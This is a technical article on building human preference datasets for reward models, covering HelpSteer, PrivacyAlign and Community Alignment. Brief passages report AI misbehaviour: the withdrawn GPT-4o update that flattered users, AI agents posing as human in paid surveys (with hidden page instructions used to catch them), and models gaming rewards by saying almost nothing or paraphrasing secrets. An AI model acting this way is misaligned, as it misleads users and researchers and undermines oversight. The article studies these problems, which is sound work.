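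In HelpSteer2, the second step removed 10% of pairs, leaving 9,125, and the third removed another 22%. NVIDIA therefore paid for more than four labels per pair it trained on. HelpSteer3 added a stricter rule, dropping any pair that even one annotator had called invalid.

For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA measured a weighted kappa of 0.489 before filtering, 0.843 after the second step and 0.878 at the end. HelpSteer3 reports 0.890 after filtering. Only the 0.489 shows how well the annotators agreed, because filtering for agreement necessarily raises kappa.

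Step 2 can't discard a pair with five labels, even if all five people chose at random. At least three of the five will always favour the same response, and labels on the same side are never more than 2 points apart. If each pair had three random labels instead, only 28% of pairs would pass. A team that copies the rule should collect the same number of labels for every pair and report agreement before filtering.

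### How good the reward models were

The best reward model trained on the HelpSteer2 data scored 94.1% on RewardBench, ahead of more than 140 others at the time. Part of the gain came from using how strongly annotators preferred one response to the other. A standard Bradley-Terry model, which ignores this strength, scored 91.5%. When Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to its strength, the score rose to 92.7%. The best model also learned from scores that annotators gave each response separately.

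By 2025, leading models had passed 95% on RewardBench, so NVIDIA moved to RM-Bench and JudgeBench, which are harder. It trained the same starting model on different data:

| Training data | Pairs, including ties | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 9,125 | 77.3% | 68.6% |
| All of HelpSteer3 | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |
| HelpSteer3: general, science and code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
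| HelpSteer3: multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |

HelpSteer3 is more than four times the size of HelpSteer2, but training on all of it gained only about a point. The choice of subset mattered more. Training on the multilingual pairs gave the best result on RM-Bench, largely because the resulting model was less affected by response length. When the incorrect response became wordier, the English model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. The English data still had a bias toward length, even with three careful labels per pair.

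The annotation instructions also affected the results. Code annotators had to consider comments and style as well as correctness, and the model trained on code alone scored only 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, which are judged solely on correctness.

DPO worked less well than reinforcement learning on this data. After DPO on the HelpSteer2 pairs, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model dropped from 55.7 to 52.8 on Arena Hard, a set of difficult questions whose answers are judged by GPT-4-Turbo. It improved a little on two other tests. With reinforcement learning using the reward model, it scored 85.0 on Arena Hard.

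### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each annotator misses it with probability *e*, independently of the others. Two annotators agree if both are right or both are wrong:

$$P(\text{agree}) = (1-e)^2 + e^2$$

If they agree on 78% of pairs, close to the rate for InstructGPT's unscreened group, *e* is about 12.6%. A majority of three is wrong when at least two of them are:

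$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = 3e^2(1-e) + e^3$$

That comes to about 4.4%. The table shows what a budget of 3,000 labels would buy at several rates of agreement.

| Raw agreement | One annotator's error rate | Majority's error rate | Wrong in 3,000 pairs labelled once | Wrong in 1,000 pairs labelled three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 24.5% | 15.1% | 735 | 151 |
| 73% | 16.1% | 6.9% | 483 | 69 |
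| 78% | 12.6% | 4.4% | 378 | 44 |
| 90% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 158 | 8 |

At 78% agreement, labelling each pair once gives 2,622 correct pairs and 378 wrong ones, while labelling each pair three times gives 956 correct and 44 wrong. Which is better for training depends on how much harm a wrong label does.

A rough calculation favours the larger set. Random errors shrink the average signal in the labels by a factor of 1 - 2*e*, and the number of examples needed to detect a weak signal grows with the inverse square of its strength. By that rule, *N* pairs with error rate *e* are worth about *N*(1 - 2*e*)² perfectly labelled pairs:

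$$3000\,(1-0.252)^2 \approx 1680, \qquad 1000\,(1-0.087)^2 \approx 830$$

So the 3,000 single labels are worth about twice as much. Their advantage shrinks as annotators get worse, but on these assumptions it never falls below a third. The calculation leaves out the cost of extra prompts and responses, which is nearly zero when a model writes them.

A team that still wants majorities should ask for a third label only when the first two disagree. This gives the same majorities as collecting three labels for every pair, but takes 2.22 labels per pair on average, so 3,000 labels cover about 1,350 pairs.

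### What experiments found

There doesn't seem to be a published test of this exact trade-off on preference pairs, and experiments on other kinds of data have given mixed results. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) argues that it is better to label many examples once if examples are cheap and the annotators are good enough. *ActiveLab* (2023) simulated annotators on robot navigation data and let an algorithm decide which examples needed another label. Relabelling helped more as errors became more common, and looked "vital" once more than 20% of labels were wrong. By the table above, annotators with that error rate would agree on about 68% of pairs.

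The closest thing to a test of repeated labeling on language model responses is a comparison of two NVIDIA datasets. In the original HelpSteer, one annotator scored each response, while in HelpSteer2 three to five did. On the hardest chat questions in RewardBench, a model trained on the older data scored no more than 60%, and one trained on HelpSteer2 scored above 80%. But NVIDIA also changed the prompts and responses, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the extra annotators.

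Reward models tolerate a fair amount of random error in the labels. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024), they kept most of their accuracy after the researchers flipped 30% of the labels, though their confidence changed. But in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), accuracy on held-out pairs from Anthropic's dataset fell from 63.6% to 55.2% as the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40%.

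Random flips are probably the mildest kind of error, though, because they don't bias the labels in any particular direction. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller set brought almost no improvement.

Correcting labels selectively may work better. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find human labels that looked wrong and flipped them, changing 25% of the labels in one dataset and 20% in another. DPO gave better results on both datasets with the flipped labels. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) likewise improved a reward model by flipping labels that appeared incorrect. However, automatic flipping may also reverse labels that reflect an annotator's unusual but sincere taste.

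A sensible compromise is to label every pair once, train a rough reward model, and have a second person review the pairs where its prediction differs most from the annotator's label. The test set should have several labels per pair from the start, because if 12.6% of its labels are wrong, even a perfect model will appear only 87.4% accurate.

### Mistakes or different views

The arithmetic assumes that every disagreement is an independent mistake. But agreement would also be 78% if 56% of pairs had an obvious winner and annotators chose at random on the rest. A majority vote would then be no more accurate than a single label, since the pairs without an obvious winner would have no right answer.

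Three labels per pair can't distinguish these two explanations, because all three annotators would agree on 67% of pairs in both cases. With four labels, about 7% of pairs will split two against two if the disagreements are independent mistakes, and 16.5% will if they are coin tosses. A team could have four people label the same 200 pairs and check whether the number of even splits is closer to 15 or 33.

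Mistakes that annotators share are harder to detect because they raise agreement. Suppose every annotator believes a false claim in 5% of pairs and so picks the wrong answer, while overall agreement is still 78%. A majority of three is then wrong 9.6% of the time, more than twice the earlier estimate, and adding annotators can't bring the rate below 5%. Anthropic's annotators made such a mistake when they preferred answers with broken web addresses. Gold labels can reveal these mistakes if the experts who set them have checked the facts.

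In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for the causes of disagreement in HelpSteer2 and in MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with four labels each. They counted a pair as diverging if annotators chose different winners and at least one had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. They then read samples from both datasets and judged why annotators had disagreed, allowing more than one cause per pair.

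| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Other annotators disagreed about when a model should refuse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites their work as showing that less than a quarter of the disagreement is pure annotation error.

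The table probably understates annotators' errors. Zhang's team worked out the causes of disagreement by reading the pairs, most of which differ in length or format, so a careless click on the longer response would look like a preference for detail. The last row also counts errors in the responses, which one annotator may have missed and another may have noticed and forgiven.

People don't agree with themselves very reliably either. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators judged some pairs again in a second session and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but if people change their minds that often, settled differences of opinion can't explain most disagreement between them. The gap between the two rates also supports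 recording how strong each preference is, since weak preferences seem less reliable.

Discussion resolves many disagreements. In *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), three annotators with PhDs ranked long research reports and initially agreed 63% of the time. After they discussed the conflicting cases, agreement rose to about 85%, and the researchers dropped the cases that were still in dispute. OpenAI's researchers had seen a similar rise when they discussed summaries. Annotators can often correct an oversight in a minute of discussion, but they will probably still disagree where their tastes differ.

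*VariErr NLI* (2024) has a more careful way to tell errors from real disagreement, though it tested this on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators gave a reason for each label. Months later, they judged whether their own reasons and other people's made sense. If an annotator rejected their own reason, the label counted as an error. If conflicting labels both had reasons that were judged to make sense, the disagreement counted as real. Each annotator spent about 41 hours on 500 items over both rounds, so a small team would have to limit this to disputed pairs. NVIDIA's written justifications would be enough to start with.

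On the same kind of task, *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) found that certain annotators consistently sided with each other, which independent mistakes wouldn't produce. In a small project, this could mean that two people read a rule differently from everyone else, which is quick to fix if someone notices. It could also reflect differences in values between groups of people, which a handful of annotators can't represent.

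### Dropping, softening or modelling disagreement

After a team has discussed its disputed pairs, it can drop those it still disagrees on, as NVIDIA does. This is simple and suits a project with a definite goal, such as shorter answers, where a pair that splits the annotators provides little information about that goal. But it discards labels the team has paid for and leaves mostly easy pairs. Stiennon and colleagues found that keeping low-confidence labels was better than dropping them.

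The team can also keep the disagreement as a soft label. If two of three annotators prefer the first response, the training target becomes a probability *q* of 2/3 instead of certainty:

$$L_{\text{soft}} = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d)$$

Here *d* is the first response's reward minus the second's. With a hard label, the loss keeps falling as *d* grows, so the model can become increasingly certain. With *q* = 2/3, the loss is lowest at *d* = 0.69, where the model gives the first response a 67% chance of being preferred. Training on each person's label separately has the same effect.

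Soft labels make a model less confident but not necessarily more accurate. When Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on all individual labels instead of the majority vote, accuracy dropped slightly, from 66.3% to 64.8% on MultiPref and from 68.3% to 67.8% on HelpSteer2. The model also did slightly worse than chance at telling divisive pairs from pairs on which people agreed.

With only one label per pair, a team can instead assume that a fixed share of labels is wrong. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) builds this error rate into the training loss and tunes it on held-out data. The 12.6% from the earlier calculation would be a reasonable first guess. But the method assumes that every label is equally likely to be wrong, which isn't true if most mistakes occur on difficult pairs.

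The most ambitious option is to model the disagreement. Zhang's team trained reward models to predict both the average reward for each response and how much people will differ about it. These models were as accurate as standard ones and somewhat better at spotting divisive pairs. Given one divisive pair and one that people agreed on, they identified the divisive one about 60% of the time. That is a modest benefit for a method that needs several labels on thousands of pairs.

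Whichever option it picks, the team should store every individual label. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets do this. It uses one that does, MultiPref, to compare crowdworkers with experts. The two groups disagreed on many pairs but ranked six models in the same order. With ten models, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time. A before-and-after comparison of one model can therefore be reliable despite many disputed labels if the improvement is large.

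### Users who label their own conversations

A team can't collect several labels per pair when users label their own conversations, because users ask different questions, which may be too private to show anyone else. Users know best what they wanted, but nobody pays them to read carefully, and the team can't check their attention with pairs whose answers are known because it doesn't choose the prompts. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a way to estimate how attentive each user is from their choices alone.

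Each user compares a response from a stronger model with one from a weaker model. An attentive user should prefer the stronger model fairly often, while one who clicks at random will choose it half the time. If attentive users choose it with probability μ, and a user's attentiveness η runs from 0 (random) to 1 (fully attentive), then:

$$P(\text{user picks the stronger model}) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \eta\,(\mu - \tfrac{1}{2})$$

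The team can estimate μ by having its own experts label a few dozen comparisons. If μ is 0.74 and a user picks the stronger model 62% of the time, η is (0.62 − 0.5)/(0.74 − 0.5) = 0.5.

But one user's record is very noisy. After 50 comparisons, the margin of error on that 62% is about 13 points, so η could be almost anything from 0 to 1. Cai and Li therefore estimate all users together. Their algorithm starts with a guess about how attentiveness varies across users, uses each person's choices to estimate how attentive that person is, updates the guess, and repeats until the guess stops changing much. The team then trains only on labels from users who seem attentive enough.

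To test this, they simulated 400 users with 50 comparisons each and trained a model with DPO. Keeping only the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised its win rate against the starting model by 1 to 6 percentage points, for example, from 63% to 67%. The filter had no effect when both responses came from the same model, as the formula predicts.

Real users would be a harder test than the simulation, in which a reward model made the attentive choices and the rest were random, exactly as the method assumes. Someone who carefully picks the weaker model's shorter answers would look inattentive, and the filter would discard their labels. Someone who always clicks on the longer answer would look attentive if the stronger model writes more. The method also gives users a worse response more often than necessary, which a small product may want to avoid.

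Ratings from attentive users can still make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful ideas. OpenAI later said it had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI did not determine how much of the problem came from the ratings. A filter for attentiveness would not have removed ratings from people who read a flattering answer closely and liked it. A team that trains on its users' choices should also test the model on pairs labelled by its own staff, including some in which the more flattering answer is worse.

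## PrivacyAlign: 1,350 pairs labelled by online workers

A team without its own users can recruit annotators through an online platform. For *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) collected 3,516 labels for 1,350 pairs from 599 people recruited this way. They published the data, the code and the text of the annotation page, so this is probably the easiest human-labelling pipeline for a small team to copy.

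PrivacyAlign is about AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as email and calendars on someone's behalf. An agent has access to a lot of private information and has to decide how much of it to pass on. In one scenario, an aid worker asks an agent to email a logistics officer a list of households that need extra food rations, with their family sizes and registration numbers. One response sends only that list, while the other adds medical notes, including measurements of malnourished children. All three annotators preferred the response without the notes, and one explained that it "only shares operational data".

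An agent can also share too little. An email without the registration numbers would protect everyone's privacy, but the logistics officer couldn't use it. Annotators therefore marked omissions as well as leaks.

### Generating the scenarios

Real examples would have exposed real people's secrets, so three open models invented all the scenarios:

1. A program drew a first name at random from US baby-name records, and a model filled in a profile with details such as occupation, religion and citizenship.
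2. The model wrote a short story, the user's instruction, and lists of which details were sensitive and which the task needed. It wrote four versions, and the program kept the one whose attributes were rarest in the data so far.
3. The model invented the results of 3 to 14 tool calls, such as emails and customer records, and buried the sensitive details among ordinary clutter.
4. An agent with no special privacy instructions attempted the task. The scenario survived only if the agent's response was reasonable but leaked something.
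5. The program removed near-duplicates and capped any single subject area at 25% of the scenarios.

The cap mattered because all three models kept generating scenarios about health. Even with the cap and an extra filter for stray medical content, healthcare appears in 20% of the final scenarios, second only to finance at 24%. A team that generates its own prompts should count how many fall under each topic before paying anyone to label them.

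This stage took up to two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors, mainly because many scenarios failed a check. A team can avoid most of this work by collecting real prompts, if they aren't confidential.

### The three-judge filter

The same three models then each wrote a response to every scenario and judged all the responses. A pair went to annotators only if:

- all three judges found both responses sensible,
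- all three agreed that at least one particular response leaked, and
- a majority agreed on which response was better.

The filter saves money, because annotators don't spend time on nonsense or on pairs without a privacy problem. But it also removes some of the pairs for which human judgement would be most valuable, such as those where three models disagree about whether a detail is too private to share. The remaining pairs are probably easier, which would raise agreement between annotators. Their 78% agreement on preferences therefore isn't directly comparable with the 73% for InstructGPT's screened annotators.

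The judge models may also all miss the same kind of leak, in which case a pair can't qualify because of that leak alone. Because the judges flagged a leak in every pair, annotators rarely compare two responses that both protect privacy but differ in usefulness. A model trained on these pairs therefore gets many examples of what to withhold but few of what to share.

Tamber and colleagues don't report how often annotators rejected the judges' choice of winner. A team that uses a similar filter could also give annotators about a hundred sensible pairs that failed it, without telling them which ones they are. If the annotators agree on a winner in most of those pairs, the filter is too strict.

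### Three pilots of five people

The researchers practised on the task themselves, then ran three trials with five annotators each on Prolific, a site for recruiting paid study participants. Based on these trials, they set a minimum length for explanations, added warnings about contradictory answers, simplified the instructions and gave each person fewer items. In the final version, each annotator read the guidelines, did one practice example and labelled six pairs.

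Five people are enough to reveal a common problem. If a third of all annotators would misread an instruction, the chance that at least one of five does so is:

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 87\%$$

A misreading that affects one person in ten has a 41% chance of appearing at least once among five people and a 79% chance among fifteen. Splitting the fifteen into three trials lets the team test each correction on people who haven't seen the earlier version.

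### The annotation page

Annotators saw the story, the user's instruction and the two responses side by side. They completed four steps:

1. For each response, tick a box if it leaks sensitive information and another if it misses relevant information. Describe each problem in at least six words.
2. Choose the better response on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, or mark the pair "unsure".
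3. Explain the choice in at least 12 words.
4. Read an AI-generated comparison of the two responses and, if necessary, revise any of the answers.

The page's instructions were to put privacy first. It also showed a warning, which annotators could dismiss, if they preferred the only response they had marked as leaking, called a tie after ticking different boxes for the two responses, or tried to save within 90 seconds. Most such cases are probably mistakes, but an annotator might reasonably prefer a very useful response with a trivial leak, and the warning discourages that choice.

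The AI comparison listed the information in each response and identified what appeared in only one, without judging whether it belonged there. This helps with long emails, where an annotator can easily miss a sentence. Annotators had to commit to an answer before seeing the comparison, because they might stick too closely to it if they read it first.

The revised labels still aren't fully independent, because an error in the comparison can mislead several annotators at once. A team that copies this step should store the labels from both before and after the comparison. The earlier labels give a cleaner measure of agreement, and the changes show whether the comparison is worth including.

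To keep the task short, the researchers didn't show annotators the emails and records that the agent had read. This made omissions hard to spot, since annotators mostly noticed a missing detail when the other response included it.

### Recruiting and checking annotators

Annotators had to be at least 21, speak fluent English and have an undergraduate degree. They also needed at least 200 earlier submissions on Prolific and an approval rate of at least 99%. They lived in more than 20 countries and earned £10 an hour. The page showed a warning if they spent less than 90 seconds on a label. At 90 seconds each, the 3,516 labels would have cost about £880 in pay. The actual cost was surely higher, since annotators also read the guidelines and many must have worked more slowly.

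Each person could take part only once, so nobody's habits could dominate the data. But six pairs are too few to show how reliable someone is, so the researchers relied heavily on the written explanations. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored every explanation from 1 to 5 for how specific it was. It also looked for several faults:

- The explanation mentions only style, or only one of the responses.
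- It argues for the response the annotator rejected.
- It contradicts the boxes the annotator ticked.
- It refers to something that isn't in the story or the responses.

The prompt restricted the judge model to checking the annotator's work, not deciding which response was better. Otherwise, the audit might remove people because their preferences differed from the model's, and the remaining labels would gradually come to resemble the model's own.

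The researchers then reviewed annotators with many flagged explanations and removed all the labels from anyone whose work they confirmed was poor. They also dropped clearly rushed labels, and "unsure" labels after checking them. They don't say how many people they removed. The 599 who remained could have produced at most 3,594 labels, so at most 78 of their labels are missing from the dataset.

Each training pair received at least two labels and each test pair at least three, with more if there was no clear majority. The averages were 2.47 and 3.35.

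Tamber and colleagues don't mention any gold items among the six pairs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: When the Math Ain't Enough*, based on a 2023 tutorial that Lambert co-presented, calls gold items the most efficient quality control in crowdsourcing. For subjective preferences, it suggests building gold items from obvious cases, for example by including a response from a weaker model.

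Gold items work better when annotators stay longer. With three gold items and a pass mark of two, half of random pickers pass. With six and a pass mark of five, only 11% do, but six items would fill a whole PrivacyAlign assignment. The items also have to be easy. A careful person who misses 5% of them fails the six-item test 3% of the time. At an error rate of 12.6%, the earlier estimate for ordinary pairs, that rises to 17%.

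An attention check is simpler. For *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), annotators labelled online posts about well-being, and three of every 30 items were instructions to select a particular label. The researchers excluded the labels of anyone who failed two of the three. This catches people who don't read the items, but not people who read them carelessly or have a chatbot choose the labels.

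### AI-written answers

If an annotator pastes both responses into a chatbot and copies its verdict, the team pays human rates for a judge model's label. The explanation audit would probably miss this, because chatbots write specific explanations that compare both responses and refer to the text, which is what the audit rewards. Tamber and colleagues don't describe any check for AI-written answers.

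The risk depends heavily on the platform. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people a survey about drones for *A Penny for Your Prompts*. In the standard version, they suspected 8% of participants on Prolific (only four people) of using AI for their written answers, and 84% on Mechanical Turk, where Anthropic had found most of its annotators. They couldn't confirm these suspicions. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, puts reported chatbot use at nearly one third in text-heavy crowd work.

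Agents that complete a whole survey without a person seem rarer, but estimates conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) flagged 11 to 16% of respondents on Mechanical Turk and no more than 1% on nine other platforms. Most of the flagged responses looked like they came from old-fashioned scripted bots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Chen, Urminsky and colleagues, 2026) found that between 6 and 41% of participants failed its AI tests, depending on the platform, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. The two papers' estimates may differ partly because they used different tests, since people who pay little attention at home can fail a test meant for machines.

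Prolific funded the study by Gordon and colleagues, two of whom work there. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's detection tool caught all 125 surveys that AI agents completed in a trial and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had earlier shown that agents can pass survey checks, objects that outsiders can't test the tool. Even if the trial was fair, a tool that misses 2% of agents could still catch 125 in a row.

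In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) told nine agents to pose as human and tested each one 40 times on a survey about AI. The table compares their results with those of Xu and Malkin, who mostly looked for people using chatbots.

| Check | People using chatbots | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Recording pasted text | The most useful signal | Caught two of the nine every time and the others never |
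| Asking about AI use | Nobody on Prolific admitted it | Only one agent regularly did |
| Completion time | Suspected users took longer, not less time | Agents built on open models came close to human times |
| Instructions hidden in the page | Not tested | The best version caught five of the nine every time and the others never |
| Written answers | Longer and more polished | Separated agents from people best |

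No single check caught every agent. Agents are also cheap enough to tempt people to use them. Running one cost from almost nothing to just under two dollars per survey, and eight of the nine cost less than the £0.75 a person earned for completing it. Hidden instructions may become less useful, because *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) warns that most advanced agents already filter out suspiciously formatted fields.

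Recording pasted text is the obvious first step for a preference task with required explanations. Annotators may copy a phrase from a response to quote it, so Xu and Malkin counted only pasted text of at least ten words that came from outside the page. They flagged people who had also copied survey text, or who pasted an answer to every open question. Blocking paste altogether worked badly on Mechanical Turk because 29% of participants gave useless answers and at least 27.5% may have used AI anyway.

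Asking annotators not to use AI also makes sense. On Prolific, four of 50 people were suspected of using AI without this request, and none of another 50 with it, though the difference could be chance. The request also stopped some commercial AI agents from completing surveys. In tests in February 2026, Claude's browser agent refused to complete a survey containing the request in all 30 attempts, and Perplexity's completed it in 7 of 30.

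These checks depend on written text. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) suggests a check for annotators who only choose labels. Chatbots label the same items, and the check measures whether each annotator agrees with other people more than the chatbots' labels would predict. Careful annotators tend to disagree with a chatbot on the same items as each other. Someone who copies a chatbot almost never disagrees with it, so their agreement with other people disappears once the check accounts for the chatbot's labels. Six pairs per person would be too few to detect this pattern.

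Whichever check is used, a person should review the evidence before removing an annotator. Suppose a test catches everyone who uses AI but also flags 2.4% of honest annotators. If 8% of 600 annotators use AI, the test flags all 48 of them along with 13 honest annotators. If only 1% use AI, it flags 6 AI users and 14 honest annotators. In practice, researchers often rely on weaker evidence. In a survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers had seen AI-generated answers in their data. Most of them had judged by writing style, and about two in five had rejected submissions.

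Ordinary carelessness may be a bigger problem than agents and chatbot use. Gordon and colleagues found that differences in quality between people on different kinds of platform mattered several times more. Platforms with their own pool of participants charged more but cost the least per usable response.

### Why 76% agreement gave a kappa of 0.12

PrivacyAlign's annotators agreed on leaks for 78.4% of responses and on omissions for 75.8%. Cohen's kappa was 0.56 for leaks but only 0.12 for omissions.

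The reason is that annotators marked an omission in only 16.5% of cases. If two people tick the omission box at random at that rate, both will tick it 2.7% of the time and both will leave it empty 69.7% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore:

$$p_e = 0.165^2 + 0.835^2 \approx 0.724$$

Putting this into the formula for kappa gives:

$$\kappa = \frac{0.758 - 0.724}{1 - 0.724} \approx 0.12$$

Annotators marked leaks in 57.6% of their training labels, so chance agreement on leaks is only about 51%. They would have had to agree on about 88% of responses for omissions to reach the same kappa as for leaks.

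Tamber and colleagues blame the low kappa largely on how rarely annotators marked omissions. That explains why two similar rates of agreement give such different kappas, but it doesn't make the omission labels reliable. On average, an annotator ticked the omission box in 16.5% of cases. Annotators disagreed about omissions in 24.2% of cases, so on average each was the only one to tick the box in half of these, or 12.1% of all cases. That leaves 4.4% in which both ticked it.

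| Label | Raw agreement | Marked by annotators | Chance agreement | Kappa | If one annotator marks it, another does too |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 78.4% | 57.6% | 51% | 0.56 | 81% |
| Omission | 75.8% | 16.5% | 72% | 0.12 | 27% |

When one annotator reported an omission, a second did so only 27% of the time, compared with the 16.5% expected by chance. The last column is easy to calculate and more informative than kappa for any problem that annotators rarely mark. A team that sees a figure as low as 27% should check whether annotators have the information they need. PrivacyAlign's annotators didn't, because the page they saw left out the records the agent had read.

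Majority votes did better. On 30 test pairs that the researchers also labelled, kappa between the majority label and theirs was 0.62 for leaks and 0.39 for omissions.

### Showing annotations to a judge model

NVIDIA found that written justifications added little when it trained a reward model to produce them. PrivacyAlign instead puts the annotators' comments in the prompt of a judge model. When the judge evaluates a new response, its prompt also contains the two original responses to the same scenario and what each annotator said about them. In the ration scenario, the prompt includes an annotator's comment that the malnutrition measurements were too private for a logistics officer. PrivacyAlign instructs the judge to treat such comments as guidance, since annotators can be wrong.

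The researchers had four judge models evaluate responses from 12 model runs. Without annotations, the average kappa between two judges was 0.47 for leaks and 0.25 for omissions. With annotations, the averages rose to 0.71 and 0.44, and agreement increased for every pair of judges.

Judges who read the same notes may agree because they repeat the same mistakes, so the comparison with the researchers' own labels is a better test. In that comparison, the judges evaluated the original responses from those 30 pairs.

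| What the judge saw | Kappa for leaks | Kappa for omissions |
|---|---|---|
| No annotations | 0.45 | 0.29 |
| Annotations of the other response in the pair | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Annotations of both responses | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| *Annotators' majority label, no judge* | 0.62 | 0.39 |

The middle row is closest to real use, because a new response has no annotations of its own. The improvement is modest. With 60 responses, each kappa for a single judge has a margin of error of roughly 0.2. GPT-5.5, the best judge without annotations, improved from 0.59 to 0.67 on leaks when it saw annotations of the other response, but fell back to 0.59 when it saw both sets. Stronger judges may therefore have less to gain. The experiments don't separate the written comments from the ticked boxes, so it isn't clear how much the comments contributed.

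### Training three small models

The researchers used the data to train two models with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. They chose reinforcement learning over DPO. For each prompt, the model wrote four responses, and a reward source compared each pair in both orders. Each response's reward was its average margin over the other three. A penalty for very short responses stopped the models from protecting privacy by saying almost nothing.

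PrivacyAlign compared two rewards based on the human data. One came from a judge that saw the annotations for the prompt. The judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, so the improvement could not have come from a stronger model. The other came from a reward model trained on the annotators' preferences and leak labels, but not on their explanations or the unreliable omission labels.

The baseline, CI-RL, uses lists of strings written by GPT-4 instead of human labels. It rewards responses that contain some strings and penalises those that contain others. A model can reveal a secret without penalty by paraphrasing it. The lists conflict in 5% of the examples, so the same text earns both a reward and a penalty.

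The main result is the clean rate, the share of responses that neither leak nor omit anything important:

| Starting model | Before training | String matching | Trained reward model | Judge with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.9% | 24.1% | 25.8% | 27.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3% | 25.7% | 18.4% | 28.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B | 19.1% | 21.9% | 26.1% | 32.6% |

The judge with annotations did best for all three models, though with 200 test scenarios a difference of two or three points could be noise. The best of these models still failed two-thirds of the time, while GPT-5.5 had a clean rate of 63% without this training.

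Training on 1,150 pairs raised the reward model's accuracy at predicting annotators' verdicts from 43–52% to 77–83%. But the models trained with it became too cautious. Nemotron's leak rate fell from 56% to 28%, while its omission rate rose from 53% to 62%. With the annotation-reading judge, leaks fell almost as far, to 29%, and omissions stayed about the same, at 51%. The reward model's training data had no omission labels, and the three-judge filter had left few pairs in which the more informative response was the better one.

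The judge with annotations can only score responses to prompts that people have already annotated, whereas a trained reward model can score responses to any prompt. This limitation may not matter much for a small project that trains on its own few thousand prompts.

The evaluation probably favours the models trained with the judge that had annotations, because their training closely resembled the test. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro determined the clean rates, and they too were given human annotations for each test scenario. The string-matching models had learned a different standard from different data.

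On PrivacyLens, an outside test whose judge had no such annotations, Nemotron's leak rate fell from 49% to 38%, but the two Qwen models improved by only about two points. Tamber and colleagues distrust that test because a model determined which details counted as sensitive. They don't report a human comparison of the models' responses before and after training, which would have avoided both problems.

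## Community Alignment: candidates that differ in ways people care about

PrivacyAlign's annotators could only choose between the two responses they were shown. If someone wanted neither, their label recorded which one they disliked less. This matters most where people's values differ. Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One annotator wants an answer that draws on religious faith, and another wants one that leaves it out. If the model has written four secular answers, the first annotator can only pick among those. More annotators would not help, because they would see the same four answers.

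*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to explain the design of Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices that Meta collected in 2025. That is far more than a small team can afford, but the dataset's main innovation costs almost nothing to copy. It is a short instruction that makes a model write candidates that reflect different values.

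### What people chose and what models wrote

The researchers first checked whether models' answers cover what people want. The polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for them, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in nationally representative samples. The survey used 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or a wedding toast. About 70% of these tested one of two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey, a long-running international poll:

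- **Traditional or secular-rational.** Traditional answers stress religion, family and respect for authority. Secular-rational answers stress reason and are more open to social change.
- **Survival or self-expression.** Survival answers stress economic and physical security. Self-expression answers stress autonomy, tolerance and having a say in decisions.

Each person saw 20 prompts with four short responses to each: one from each end of a dimension, one balanced between them, and the default answer from Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B. Choosing a traditional or survival response counted as 0, a balanced one as 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one as 1. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores on it. Then 21 models answered the same prompts freely, and GPT-4o judged where each answer fell relative to the balanced one.

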